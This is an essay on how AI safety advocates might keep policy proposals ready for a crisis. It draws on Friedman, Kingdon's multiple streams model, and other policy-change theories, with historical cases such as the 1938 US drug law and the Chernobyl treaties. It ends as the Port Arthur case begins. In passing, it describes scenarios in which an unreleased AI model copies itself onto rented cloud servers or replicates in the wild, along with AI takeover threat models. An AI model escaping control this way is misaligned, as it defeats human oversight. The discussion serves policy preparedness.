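# Preparing AI policy proposals in advance of a crisis

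## What does it mean to keep policy proposals ready for a crisis?

Preparing policy proposals before a crisis is a strategy for people who want a change that governments will not currently make. They work out the change in detail, keep it in circulation, and wait for an event that sends officials looking for answers. The best-known statement of this strategy is in the American economist Milton Friedman's preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, a book that argues for free markets and limited government. Economic Sociology's *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023) reproduces the passage. Friedman writes that institutions, especially governments, resist change, which he calls "a tyranny of the status quo". He argues that change happens only when a crisis strikes, or when people believe one has, and that what they do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around".

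Friedman concluded that advocates should use the years between crises to develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them "alive and available" until "the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable". Developing alternatives is ordinary policy work, but keeping them alive is more unusual because it means publishing, teaching and defending them for years with little hope that anyone will adopt them, so that a minister who suddenly needs one can find it. Officials under pressure choose among the ideas available to them, which can include those of rival groups, and Friedman did not promise that the best one would win.

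The advice does not depend on Friedman's politics. In Pluralistic's *Ideas Lying Around* (2023), the writer Cory Doctorow calls Friedman a monster but quotes the same lines and agrees with them.

### From Friedman to AI policy

Most people who have applied this thinking to AI belong to the AI safety community, made up of researchers, advocates and funders whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), a critical essay, traces the community's ideas to debates among academics and on the internet, especially within the Rationalist and Effective Altruist movements. Much of the writing about crises appeared on two of those movements' websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum.

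Writers on AI risk were discussing crises before they began citing Friedman. In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (March 2020) asked which alarming events might change the minds of governments and AI researchers. The EA Forum's reference entry *Warning shot* lists several later posts. One from April 2022 uses comparable cases to consider how the world would respond to such an event. Another, from September 2022, is about possible lessons from the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island.

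By July 2023, people were discussing this strategy publicly, though without crediting Friedman. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI* (2023), Klein, a journalist, predicted that Congress would legislate on AI after something went wrong in a fairly banal way: a death, a failure of critical infrastructure, or a huge scam. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested keeping ambitious ideas in a drawer until then. Klein wanted them on a shelf, where other people could reach them. He added two conditions: the ideas must come from a source that officials have reason to trust, and that source must already have some relationship with them. Klein had seen think tanks produce reports that seemed to have no readers, but he said that even if a report had only seven, five would be congressional staff who had to work on the issue.

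*The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, posted on LessWrong in early 2025, appears to be the earliest AI policy post to invoke Friedman by name. It tries to explain why policymakers in Washington are easy to meet and many agree in principle about AI risk, yet nothing happens. The post treats policy change as a coordination problem. Many people in the US federal system can block a change, so the default is to do nothing until a crisis leads enough of them to move at once. An advocate who asks a busy official to champion something far outside the Overton window (the range of policies that politicians treat as acceptable) therefore seems not to understand the official's constraints. The post advises advocates to wait, drop weak pitches, and use a good-enough crisis to say "Called it" and point to "a binder of policy proposals". To do that, they must have published their predictions and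 proposals beforehand.

John endorsed Friedman's framing at about 90% strength, doubting only that crises are the sole source of real change. A commenter supported that doubt by noting that the second Trump administration was making many changes outside the Overton window without a crisis. This is good evidence against the claim that only crises produce real change, but it is a weaker objection to preparing proposals in advance, since a president with a governing majority has means of forcing change that outside advocates lack. Another commenter pointed out that political scientists, including John Kingdon, had studied how sudden events move policy without relying on Friedman, whose name can make a neutral conversation harder.

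The idea spread quickly after that. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists questions about which events might serve as warnings, which cheap measures could prepare the world for them, and how a warning could lead to useful change. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend a related approach, in which governments avoid overregulation in the short term while building their capacity to act later. By 2026, Kokotajlo, who had asked in 2020 about alarming events, was promoting "AI 2040: Plan A", a detailed plan for delaying superintelligence, on a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare.

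### Warning shots, ready-made proposals and triggers

A warning shot is an AI incident that reveals a danger of much greater harm while there is still time to act. Kokotajlo's 2020 definition instead requires the event to change the minds of a substantial fraction of the relevant people. The EA Forum entry requires a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a later forum post, includes any public display of misalignment (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions) that falls short of an existential disaster. If warning shots are defined by the alarm they cause, then they alarm people by definition, whereas a definition based on what the incident reveals can include incidents that everybody ignores.

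A ready-made proposal is a policy that someone has worked out before a crisis in enough detail for officials to adopt it quickly. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, imagine a crisis in which an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Unlike a general demand that government "regulate AI", a ready-made proposal for this crisis would specify who detects the escape, which agency takes charge, whom that agency consults, and what legal powers it holds, such as access to the cloud companies and authority to order a shutdown.

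The definition covers both such emergency plans and permanent laws that become politically possible only because of an emergency. Advocates can have one without the other. A 2026 opinion article on ArcaMax argues that California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, with their annual safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and penalties, suit ongoing oversight but offer no procedure for when a crisis hits.

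A trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that activates a proposal or plan when met. Leading AI developers have adopted voluntary triggers called if-then commitments, under which they apply certain safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous capability. These commitments are attractive because, as Mengesha and colleagues explain, they fix who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. They can also take effect before anyone is harmed, unlike a plan that waits for a disaster. But people disagree about where the threshold should lie and whether a model has crossed it. Developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

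### Four claims

Holding proposals ready reduces AI risk only if four things are true:

1. A crisis will come in time.
2. Officials and the public will read it as a reason to act.
3. A prepared proposal will do better than an improvised one.
4. The proposal's authors, or allies of theirs, will get a hearing.

One worry about timing is that small incidents will come early and change little, while incidents large enough to shock governments will come too late. A contributor to the discussion of *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suspects that a disaster with 100,000 deaths would require AI able to replicate and adapt on its own in the wild, and that by then the chance to act may have passed.

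Even a timely and frightening event needs interpreting. Holly Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, reports often hearing from allies that "we just have to hope for warning shots", as if people who saw a smaller disaster would at once accept the community's explanation and its remedies. Elmore thinks this is a fantasy. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to a book on extinction risk from AI, takes a similar view and predicts that humanity might well respond minimally or in a way that backfires. Neither text shows that a warning shot must fail to persuade people, but both undercut the assumption that the event itself determines how the public interprets it.

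Preparing a proposal before a crisis could make it more likely to pass, or could make it reduce more risk once it has passed. On the first point, gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem* claims confidently that existing drafts, existing relationships and people whom Congress already trusts determine almost all the content of crisis legislation. The case that preparation improves the policy itself is less clear. *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning*, a LessWrong post, warns that governments without a good answer to hand may choose policies that sound right but do damage, such as strict limits on releasing AI models with no limits on training them. A commenter disputed the example, arguing that limits on release would cut investment and so slow development anyway. The post's author replied that such limits would also hide what the companies were building and prevent weaker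 systems from being tested in the real world first. Since even people who share a goal can disagree about whether a simple measure would help, it is better to have these arguments before an emergency.

Governments can also prepare for the wrong emergency. Mengesha and colleagues note that pandemic influenza was the top risk on Britain's official register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate spread by people without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19. They conclude that planners should test the capabilities a government needs across many different scenarios instead of preparing for only the most likely one. This favors AI proposals that would be useful after several kinds of accident.

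Even a good, well-timed proposal may lose to a worse one from a source policymakers already know. One commenter on the Friedman post warned policymakers to expect many ready-made proposals from groups that vary widely in honesty and forecasting skill.

The strategy works only if all four claims hold, so its chance of success is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before. If each were 70%, for illustration, the chance of success would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Raising any one of them to 90% would lift the total to about 31%. Advocates can do little about whether a crisis arrives, but they can influence how people understand it, what policy text is available and who trusts the people offering it. Even if the total is low, preparing can be worthwhile when it takes few resources and the stakes are high, but a low total is a reason to do other things as well. *Warning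 shots for AI existential risk* also argues that policymakers should not wait for a warning shot, because it is quite plausible that none will produce an adequate response.

### The point of no return

Having proposals ready "in time" implies a deadline. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) proposes the "point of no return", "the day we lose most of our ability to reduce ...", which is a better deadline than the date of the catastrophe. The point of no return might be the day a dangerous system goes into use or finishes training, or a day years earlier when weaker systems change the course of events for the worse.

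In the essay, Kokotajlo argued against using economic growth to judge how close transformative AI is. Faster growth and the loss of control would both be effects of new AI capabilities, but possibly of different capabilities and after different delays. Nobody has shown that the two should coincide. Kokotajlo compares this to European colonialism. By 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and directly ruled most of the Americas, while world output still seemed to follow its ancient trend. Kokotajlo calls the analogy far from perfect, and it shows only that power can shift well before economic statistics do.

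The definition depends on who "we" are. In an earlier essay, *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo specified "we AI risk reducers" and gave three examples. In the first, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and rivals will build their own before anyone can persuade them not to. In the second, weaker AI systems earn so much money that political opposition to slowing development has become too strong. In the third, AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that governments will not listen to warnings, or the community of worried researchers has fallen apart. No AI has taken control in any of these examples. In the second and third, a legislature or a company's board could still change course, but the people trying to convince it have run out of options.

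Each actor therefore has its own point of no return, and advocates may pass theirs years before a head of government does. This is much of the appeal of preparing early. If a legislator's staff already has a proposal, it can still have an effect after its authors have lost their access, as long as someone with power takes it up. The authors must finish drafting and make their contacts while officials still talk to them, but the crisis only has to come while officials can still act. Kokotajlo added that influence may decline over several years, and that the decline may have already begun. Others hold that lost influence can return.

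Some in the AI safety community believe that their access to officials has shrunk. They reason that as AI becomes a matter of state power and very large profits, officials hear from companies and security agencies that have far more to offer than a few worried researchers. National politics has reinforced this belief. In early 2025 a commenter on the Friedman post described the new US administration as unwilling to consider even minimal regulation of AI, and the ArcaMax article describes the March 2026 federal framework, which calls for faster deployment, as a step backwards. Others are more optimistic about access. John's post is based on the observation that anyone can book a meeting with congressional staff, and a commenter there thought access was "dramatically better than a year ago" because new leaders had vague aims and needed specific programs to fulfill them. Another commenter replied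 that fewer officials remained and that those who did were avoiding attention. Landau-Taylor, a critic of the community, calls its ideas "now-influential". The Federation of American Scientists, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, reports a flood of applications to a policy fellowship whose new class works on AI safety. This is good evidence that people want to do the work, but only weak evidence that officials will listen to them.

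## How does a crisis turn an available idea into policy?

Friedman's remark about ideas "lying around" doesn't explain how an official comes to choose one. One of the most widely used explanations is the multiple streams model, which the American political scientist John Kingdon set out in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He based it on 247 interviews about health and transport policy with people in and around the US federal government in the late 1970s.

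Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the model to the "garbage can" theory of organizations that Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. In the organizations they described, problems, solutions, people and occasions for deciding often exist separately and combine unpredictably. They rejected the textbook sequence in which leaders identify a problem, staff work out the options and leaders choose the best one. Kingdon applied their theory to national government. In passages that University of Utah's *Garbage Can* reproduces, he writes that people produce solutions for their own reasons, such as keeping a job or expanding their unit, and carry their pet solutions from one decision to the next.

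### Problems, policies and politics

*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes the three "streams" into which Kingdon divided this activity. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem that government should deal with. They can attend to only a few conditions at a time, and they don't necessarily notice the most serious ones. A change in a statistic can alert them. For example, a jump in unemployment from 6% to 10% causes alarm, while a country used to 10% may ignore it. Feedback about a failing program or a sudden event such as a plane crash can also alert them. Somebody still has to persuade officials that the condition is a public problem. *From policy theory to application*, a conference draft by Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis on how to test the model, calls this person a "problem broker".

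The policy stream contains the solutions. Specialists in universities, interest groups, government offices and legislators' staffs produce, criticize and combine them, usually out of public view. The politics stream contains whatever makes officials willing and able to act: who holds the government and the legislature, what organized interests want, and the "national mood". Kingdon used this term for the climate of opinion as politicians perceive it, which they can get wrong. Herweg and colleagues describe a study of Germany's labor market reforms in which Reimut Zohlnhöfer used politicians' memoirs to show that key figures had misjudged the national mood.

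The case for preparing early is that the streams move at different speeds. Attention can move to a new problem within days, but a major policy that specialists and officials will accept usually takes years to develop. If drafting starts only when attention arrives, attention will probably have moved elsewhere by the time the draft is finished. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. If so, a ready-made proposal also gives a minister a reason to keep talking about the problem.

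### What an idea needs to survive

Kingdon compared the policy stream to the "primeval soup" in which biologists think life began. Many ideas float about in it, they collide and recombine, and a few last. Kingdon listed five conditions for lasting:

- **Technical feasibility.** The proposal would work if officials carried it out. A rule that AI developers must prove their models safe fails here if nobody knows how to do the proof.
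- **Fit with values.** Specialists in the field find its aims and its effects on fairness and efficiency acceptable.
- **Tolerable cost.** This condition often produces slimmed-down versions of the original idea.
- **Public acceptance.** The public, or a part of it that matters for the issue, would put up with the proposal.
- **Political receptivity.** Elected decision makers have a reasonable chance of being open to it.

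Cairney and Zahariadis note that a proposal officials can carry out under current law also has an advantage over one that needs major legislation. For AI, this favors giving new instructions to an existing agency over creating a new one.

A proposal comes to meet these conditions through a process Kingdon called "softening up." Its advocates bring up the idea over lunch, circulate papers, testify at hearings and get a bill introduced that they know will fail. They revise the proposal in response to objections and present it again. With repetition, people who first found the idea outlandish may come to see it as ordinary. Kingdon wrote that this process often takes years and may never end.

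A detailed plan kept private is therefore not ready in Kingdon's sense, even if the legal drafting is perfect. But during softening up, each round of amendment makes a proposal easier to adopt and may remove the provision that would have reduced the risk. An AI bill could begin with a power to halt dangerous training runs and, after five years of compromise, require only an annual report. Kingdon's model explains why the weaker bill is more likely to pass, but provides no evidence that it would work.

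The conditions may also vary between countries, since Kingdon derived them from policymaking in Washington. In a Chinese case that Cairney and Zahariadis discuss, the political scientist Xufeng Zhu found that a politically acceptable proposal benefited from being technically infeasible. Because the bureaucracy could not handle the proposal routinely, it drew the outside attention needed to change established rules.

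### Windows and the people who use them

A policy window is a short period in which officials are paying attention to a problem, an acceptable solution exists, and they have the motive and the power to adopt it. A change in the problem stream or in politics can open one. Some windows are predictable, such as those opened by annual budgets and elections, but disasters come without warning, and nobody can tell how long their windows will stay open. A large disaster also prompts many demands at once. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, advocates pressed for action on airport security, national defense, civil liberties and many other issues. Cairney and Zahariadis write that most windows for major change close before anyone uses them.

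In Kingdon's model, the three streams have to be joined by a policy entrepreneur, a person or group that puts time, money and reputation into promoting a particular proposal. Kingdon's followers call this step coupling. The entrepreneur persuades officials that the event everyone is discussing is an example of a certain problem, that the proposal would solve it, and that adopting it would benefit them politically. Kingdon thought that successful entrepreneurs were persistent, well connected and able to negotiate, and that they had some claim to a hearing, such as expertise, speaking for a large group or holding office. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) condenses the advice to framing the problem, having a solution ready, and using the opportunity when it comes.

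Because outside experts rarely have the votes to pass a proposal, Herweg and colleagues distinguish the policy entrepreneur, who develops it, from the "political entrepreneur", an elected leader who takes it over and puts together a majority. An AI researcher can be a policy entrepreneur but not a political one. On this account, before a crisis the researcher needs at least one minister or influential legislator who would use political capital on the proposal.

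The same draft states the model's core hypothesis that agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready for coupling, and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. The hypothesis is about the agenda, the list of subjects that officials are taking seriously. A proposal can reach the agenda and still fail in committee. In *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2025) word the assumption more broadly to include policy change, but they also present it as probabilistic.

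### Which events focus attention

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, for a disaster, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's own illness. *During Disaster* (2021) calls that usage imprecise and uses a narrower 1997 definition by the political scientist Thomas Birkland. Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that people can reasonably see as harmful, or as revealing the possibility of greater harm in future. The harm falls mainly on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at about the same time.

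Under the clause about greater future harm, an event that injures few people can count as a warning shot. The clause about timing matters because officials who learn of a disaster at the same time as everyone else have no extra time to prepare an explanation. An AI accident that a company investigated for weeks before disclosing would still meet the definition, since officials and the public would learn of it together, but the company would have had time to prepare its account.

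Birkland tested the idea in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in American politics. He found that an event's effect depended heavily on whether there was an organized community that could use it. Scientists and engineers formed such a community around earthquakes. They had already worked out what they wanted from government, and after an earthquake they asked Congress for research and for measures to reduce future damage. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and Congress talked more about relief for the victims. Both the nuclear industry and its critics were organized, so each side used nuclear accidents to press its case, and a long argument followed.

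This is the most useful finding in the literature for anyone thinking of preparing AI proposals, though it is based on four kinds of event in one country. Earthquakes and hurricanes also differ in ways unrelated to lobbying, such as how well engineers understood the remedies. AI is more like nuclear power than earthquakes, because the AI safety community and the companies it wants to regulate are both organized, and both would have arguments to make after an AI accident.

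In a conference paper, Birkland (2018) questioned the idea that a disaster reduces ambiguity by showing everyone what the real problem is. In this literature, ambiguity means that people can understand the same problem in several ways, while uncertainty means that they lack information. If an AI system disabled a hospital network, investigators could reduce the uncertainty by finding out what the system did. Their report might not settle whether the event was a failure of AI safety, a crime by the person who deployed the system, or a sign that hospitals had neglected their computer security, and each interpretation would lead to a different law. Many competing stories can make the ambiguity worse. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a 2026 article, uses COVID-19 as its example of a huge focusing event that arrived together with misinformation and political polarization.

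### Long stability and sudden change

Kingdon explained why a particular idea succeeds at a particular time. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), asked why policy in most fields barely changes for decades and then changes a lot at once. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, borrowing a term from evolutionary biology.

Their explanation begins with the fact that legislators cannot follow every subject, so they leave most of them to small groups of specialists, officials and interested companies. Such a group can hold a "policy monopoly" as long as outsiders accept its favorable picture of the subject and no other institution claims authority over it. Critics break the monopoly by changing that picture and by taking the issue to a new venue, such as a court, another congressional committee or a state government. New participants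 bring more bad news, which attracts still more participants.

If officials adjusted government budgets smoothly as circumstances changed, the yearly percentage changes in spending should roughly follow a bell curve. Researchers in this tradition instead find a large cluster of tiny changes, few moderate ones, and many more very large ones than a bell curve would predict. This pattern supports the general picture of friction followed by sudden change, but it does not show that crises cause the large changes.

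One of the book's own cases suggests that a policy monopoly can break without a crisis. In the 1950s, American nuclear power had a favorable image and a protected regulator. By the early 1970s, critics had brought the subject to new committees, courts and state governments, and news coverage had turned hostile. The monopoly had already broken by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. People who hope for an AI crisis may therefore be giving too much weight to the event and too little to the slower work of involving new committees, courts and regulators beforehand.

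### Why a shock is not enough

Paul Sabatier, who developed the advocacy coalition framework with Hank Jenkins-Smith from the late 1980s, studied people who fight over a policy for ten years or more. He grouped them into coalitions of legislators, officials, researchers, journalists and lobbyists who share basic beliefs about the subject and coordinate their actions. Members fairly easily give up minor beliefs, such as which reporting form works best. They hold on to their "policy core" beliefs, such as whether government should restrain an industry at all, and interpret new evidence in light of them.

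In most policy fields one coalition dominates. An outside shock, such as a disaster, a recession or a change of government, can weaken it by moving public opinion, money or legal authority to its rivals. Sabatier considered such a shock necessary for major change but not sufficient, because the weaker coalition still has to exploit it. Later versions of the framework allow other routes to major change, including failures within the policy field itself, gradual learning and negotiated settlements. The dominant coalition will also explain the shock in a way that leaves its own policy intact. After an AI accident, for example, people who think regulation does more harm than good might conclude that one company was careless, or that defenders need better AI.

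A prepared text matters less in this account than in Kingdon's. A draft bill will not persuade a committee chair whose core beliefs conflict with it. It could help after an election has replaced the chair, and a coalition that had spent years recruiting legislators and officials could then act on it at once.

### How attention fades

Advocates who get a hearing must also act quickly, because public attention often fades. In the 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs proposed that attention to many domestic problems goes through five stages. At first, experts worry about a problem while the public ignores it. A dramatic event then causes alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem quickly. Next, people realize that a solution would require sacrifices, often their own. Interest declines as they grow discouraged, bored or distracted by another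 issue. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, although usually more than it did at the start.

Downs expected this cycle for problems that hurt only a minority at any one time, stem from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and do not stay exciting for long. AI accidents plausibly meet the first two conditions. It is doubtful that they meet the third, because new capabilities and incidents keep the subject in the news. An issue that returns every few months might offer several policy windows, or people might tire of it.

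The cycle implies that advocates should ask for the costly part of a proposal while the public is alarmed, before legislators start counting the cost, and that they should ask for something that lasts. Downs observed that agencies and programs created when interest peaks usually persist after the public has moved on. Baumgartner and Jones emphasize this even more, arguing that a burst of attention leaves behind institutions that shape policy for decades. An AI inspectorate with its own budget and legal powers could keep working for years after the public loses interest, while a voluntary pledge would depend on the attention that produced it.

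### The contest over what happened

After a crisis, people argue over what happened, how serious it was, who is to blame and what should follow. Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell call this a framing contest in *Crisis exploitation* (2009). Some participants present the event as an unfortunate incident that calls for no change. Others present it as a threat to a sound system, which people should rally to defend. Critics treat it as an opportunity to expose faults in the system and replace it.

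The paper compares 15 crises that set off such contests, including Hurricane Katrina and the 2004 Madrid train bombings. It examines the effects on the politicians in charge separately from the effects on policy, because either can change without the other. A minister may resign while the policy stays the same, or a government may stay in power by adopting its critics' reform.

The comparison produced several factors that might explain the outcomes. Leaders escape blame more easily if most people accept that the cause was outside the leaders' control, as with a flood, than if it appears to lie in the leaders' own decisions. Timing also matters, including how long the leaders have held office and how close the next election is. The forum matters too, because an inquiry by independent experts produces a different argument from one run by politicians. Change should be easiest when critics can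 trace the harm to an existing policy and the people in office have little reason to defend it, perhaps because they inherited it.

The study presents these factors as foundations for a theory, and its evidence supports no more than that. Fifteen cases are few for so many possible causes, and because all 15 involved a framing contest, they cannot show how often a crisis passes without one. The study does establish that similar shocks can end very differently, and that people proposing a policy have to win the argument about what went wrong before anyone will ask them what to do next. After an AI accident, they would therefore need investigators, technical evidence and credible spokespeople available in the first days, as well as a bill.

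### Where the accounts disagree

Blending these theories into general advice to be ready and well connected hides their differences. Suppose a serious AI accident happens next month, and a bill to license the most powerful models has been sitting in a congressional committee for three years.

Kingdon's model implies that the bill has a fair chance if specialists have already accepted it and a skilled advocate can reach a willing legislator within weeks. The advocacy coalition framework implies that it will fail, or pass in a harmless form, unless the accident or an election has shifted power away from opponents of regulation. The two differ over what a well-made proposal can achieve without such a shift. For Kingdon, officials' preferences are often unclear, and a good advocate can reframe a proposal to suit them. Herweg and colleagues give the example of a social democratic government that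 accepts cuts in unemployment benefits because they are presented as a way to reduce unemployment. Sabatier expected core beliefs to resist such persuasion.

Downs and the punctuated equilibrium school of Baumgartner and Jones disagree about what happens after a burst of alarm. If Downs is right, enthusiasm fades once people see how much a solution would require, and a bill that has not passed within a few months will probably wait for the next accident. Baumgartner and Jones would expect that once the old monopoly has broken, new participants may keep the subject on the agenda for years and carry through a change much larger than the accident seemed to justify.

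The accounts also differ on how much the size of the disaster matters. Kingdon thought that some problems are large enough to "bowl over everything" in their way. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell give more weight to how people interpret the crisis, and Birkland's evidence suggests that organization is important. If either of these last two views is right, a small AI incident with a clear cause and a prepared constituency could change policy more than a much deadlier one whose cause stays in dispute.

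### Can anyone recognize a window in advance?

Critics of the multiple streams model complain that its windows can be identified only in hindsight. Sabatier, whose own framework competes with it, objected in 2007 that the model lacked explicit hypotheses and was hard to prove wrong. An analyst can explain a law's passage by saying that a window was open and the streams had joined, and explain a failure by saying that the window was too small or the entrepreneur not skilled enough. Cairney and Zahariadis, who defend the model, concede that its users have not fully explained how anyone knows that a window has opened.

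The same difficulty affects the evidence for preparing proposals. Imagine 100 alarming events, 90 of which occur when a proposal is ready, and suppose that major laws follow 10 of the 100. A historian who studies only those 10 may find that 9 had a proposal waiting, and may conclude that preparation helped. But laws followed 9 of the 90 events with a proposal and 1 of the 10 without one. Both rates are 10%, so preparation would have made no difference. The historian could discover this only by also studying the 90 events that no major law followed, and scholars seldom write about such events.

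The large amount of research has not solved the problem. One review that Cairney and Zahariadis cite found 311 meaningful applications of the model published between 2000 and 2014, across at least 65 countries, and later reviews have raised the count to 645 journal articles. Most of the references to Kingdon that the earlier review found were superficial, and few authors tested a hypothesis.

Defenders have replied by making the model stricter. Cairney and Zahariadis offer five hypotheses, including that entrepreneurs join the streams more often when they are persistent, have better access to people in power and build lasting coalitions. Herweg and colleagues propose observable signs for each part of the model. A window opens in the politics stream when the government or legislature changes hands or the national mood shifts. A window opens in the problem stream only if an indicator worsens,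 a program visibly fails or a focusing event occurs, and policymakers also think the matter is important. They argue that the best sign that policymakers think so is politicians' belief that their re-election is at risk, and that researchers should look for evidence of this belief, ideally in interviews given at the time.

They also want scholars to study windows that led to no policy change. Zahariadis did this in a 1996 study of the privatization of British Rail, which came in 1993. Four political windows and two problem windows had opened between 1974 and 1992 without leading to privatization. Comparing these failures with the eventual success, Zahariadis found that the position and strategy of the policy entrepreneurs mattered a great deal. Monoka Venters and colleagues traced the failure of a national sales tax for education under President Nixon to conditions in the politics stream.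 Both studies support the model's claim that a problem and an available solution are not enough, but neither can be used to estimate how much a ready solution raises the odds of policy change.

Other tests have cast doubt on the model's assumption that the problem and policy streams are separate. Scott Robinson and Warren Eller studied school policy in Texas and found the two hard to distinguish, because the same people took part in both. This is partly true of AI policy, where many of the researchers who warn of catastrophic risk also write the proposed remedies. The overlap saves time but lets opponents say that the researchers have exaggerated the problem to sell the solution.

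The stricter version is still open to hindsight bias. "Receptivity among elected decision makers" is very close to the outcome it should predict, and an analyst who knows that a bill passed will easily find signs that legislators were receptive. Researchers could avoid this bias by scoring AI proposals against Kingdon's conditions now, publishing the scores, and checking after the next serious incident which proposals officials took up.

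## When have prepared proposals been adopted after a crisis?

Kingdon and Sabatier disagreed about how much a finished proposal contributes once an alarming event has happened. This section examines five reforms: the American drug law of 1938, two nuclear treaties of 1986, Australia's firearms agreement of 1996, the American bank rescue of 2008, and the consumer finance agency that Congress created in 2010. In each case, somebody had written at least part of the measure before the government adopted it. The cases show which parts of a prepared text governments used, which parts they replaced, and how likely it is that they would have done much the same without it. They can't show how often preparation works, because all five measures were adopted.

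### The drug law of 1938

A bill to replace the American food and drug law of 1906 reached Congress in 1933 and stayed there for five years. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforced the old law, kept attention on the subject with an exhibit of harmful and worthless products that a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors". All of the products were legal, according to the FDA's short history of the law, *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act*.

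In the fall of 1937, a Tennessee company, Massengill, began selling sulfanilamide, a new antibacterial drug, in a liquid form that would appeal to children. It had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze, without testing the mixture for safety. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) counts 105 deaths. The law at the time did not require safety tests. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the company had broken only a labeling rule that reserved the word "elixir" for medicines containing ethanol. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to search for the product, and they recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons, the rest having been drunk by patients.

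The disaster exposed a specific gap in the law. According to ACSH, an advocacy group, mothers of young victims wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt, and women's organizations rallied for the strongest possible law. Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938, about eight months after the deaths.

According to the FDA's history, the public outcry pushed the bill through Congress and reshaped its drug provisions so that such a poisoning could not happen again. Under the new law, a company had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. This rule, for which the law is best known, was a response to the disaster, but Congress could attach it to the much larger bill that the reformers had kept alive.

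Wax told The Scientist that "it took a disaster like this to get the senators to vote", and the bill's five years of delay support this. Without a bill waiting, Congress could still easily have passed a short law requiring safety tests for new drugs, since the gap was obvious and the remedy simple. It seems less likely that Congress would also have rewritten the rules on food and cosmetics within eight months, since the elixir was neither. Preparation probably made the law broader, while the disaster got it passed and led to its most important drug provision. On drugs, the law went little further than the danger the disaster had revealed, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until Congress amended it in 1962.

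### The Chernobyl conventions

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986, and radioactive material drifted over other countries before the Soviet government had told them anything. Governments responded through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy. Its board made a decision about new agreements on May 21, and experts from member states then negotiated working drafts. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, the special session that adopted the text ran from September 24 to 26, ending five months after the explosion.

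The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* entered into force on October 27 and has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. A second convention, adopted at the same session, covers assistance after an accident.

The drafters of the two 1986 conventions could start from guidelines the IAEA had issued after an earlier accident. *The IAEA Emergency Response System* describes the agency's part in emergency planning as minor until Three Mile Island in 1979, which led the agency to review its arrangements and issue two sets of guidelines. One set covered mutual assistance in a nuclear emergency. The other covered which events governments should report, and how they should plan and share information when radioactive material crosses a border. The IAEA's published record of the 1986 negotiations reprints both sets alongside the working drafts. Each convention covers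 the same subject as one set of guidelines, which suggests that the drafters worked from them, though it doesn't establish how much of the wording survived.

International civil servants and technical experts had kept the guidelines available. No public campaign promoted them, and one was hardly needed, because after the accident governments turned to the organization that held them.

After Chernobyl, governments turned voluntary guidance into treaty obligations, but narrow ones. The duty to notify applies only to accidents that could release radioactive material across a border and affect safety in another state. Governments argued about this limit, and the IAEA's record contains several proposals on the convention's scope, as well as declarations about accidents that its first article leaves out. *Chernobyl: Its Implications for International Atomic Energy Regulation*, a law journal note,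 later recommended amending the convention to cover lesser incidents. The other treaty is also modest. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* explains that states must tell the agency which experts and equipment they could offer, but each decides for itself whether to help when another state asks.

These limits help explain why governments agreed to the treaties so quickly. Neither treaty allowed outsiders to inspect a reactor or shut one down, and governments did not agree on a convention about the safety of nuclear plants until 1994. Some agreement on notification would probably have followed Chernobyl even without the guidelines, because the need for a duty to notify was obvious and governments could accept one easily. The earlier work probably saved months of drafting and settled the division into two treaties.

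### Port Arthur and Australia's gun laws

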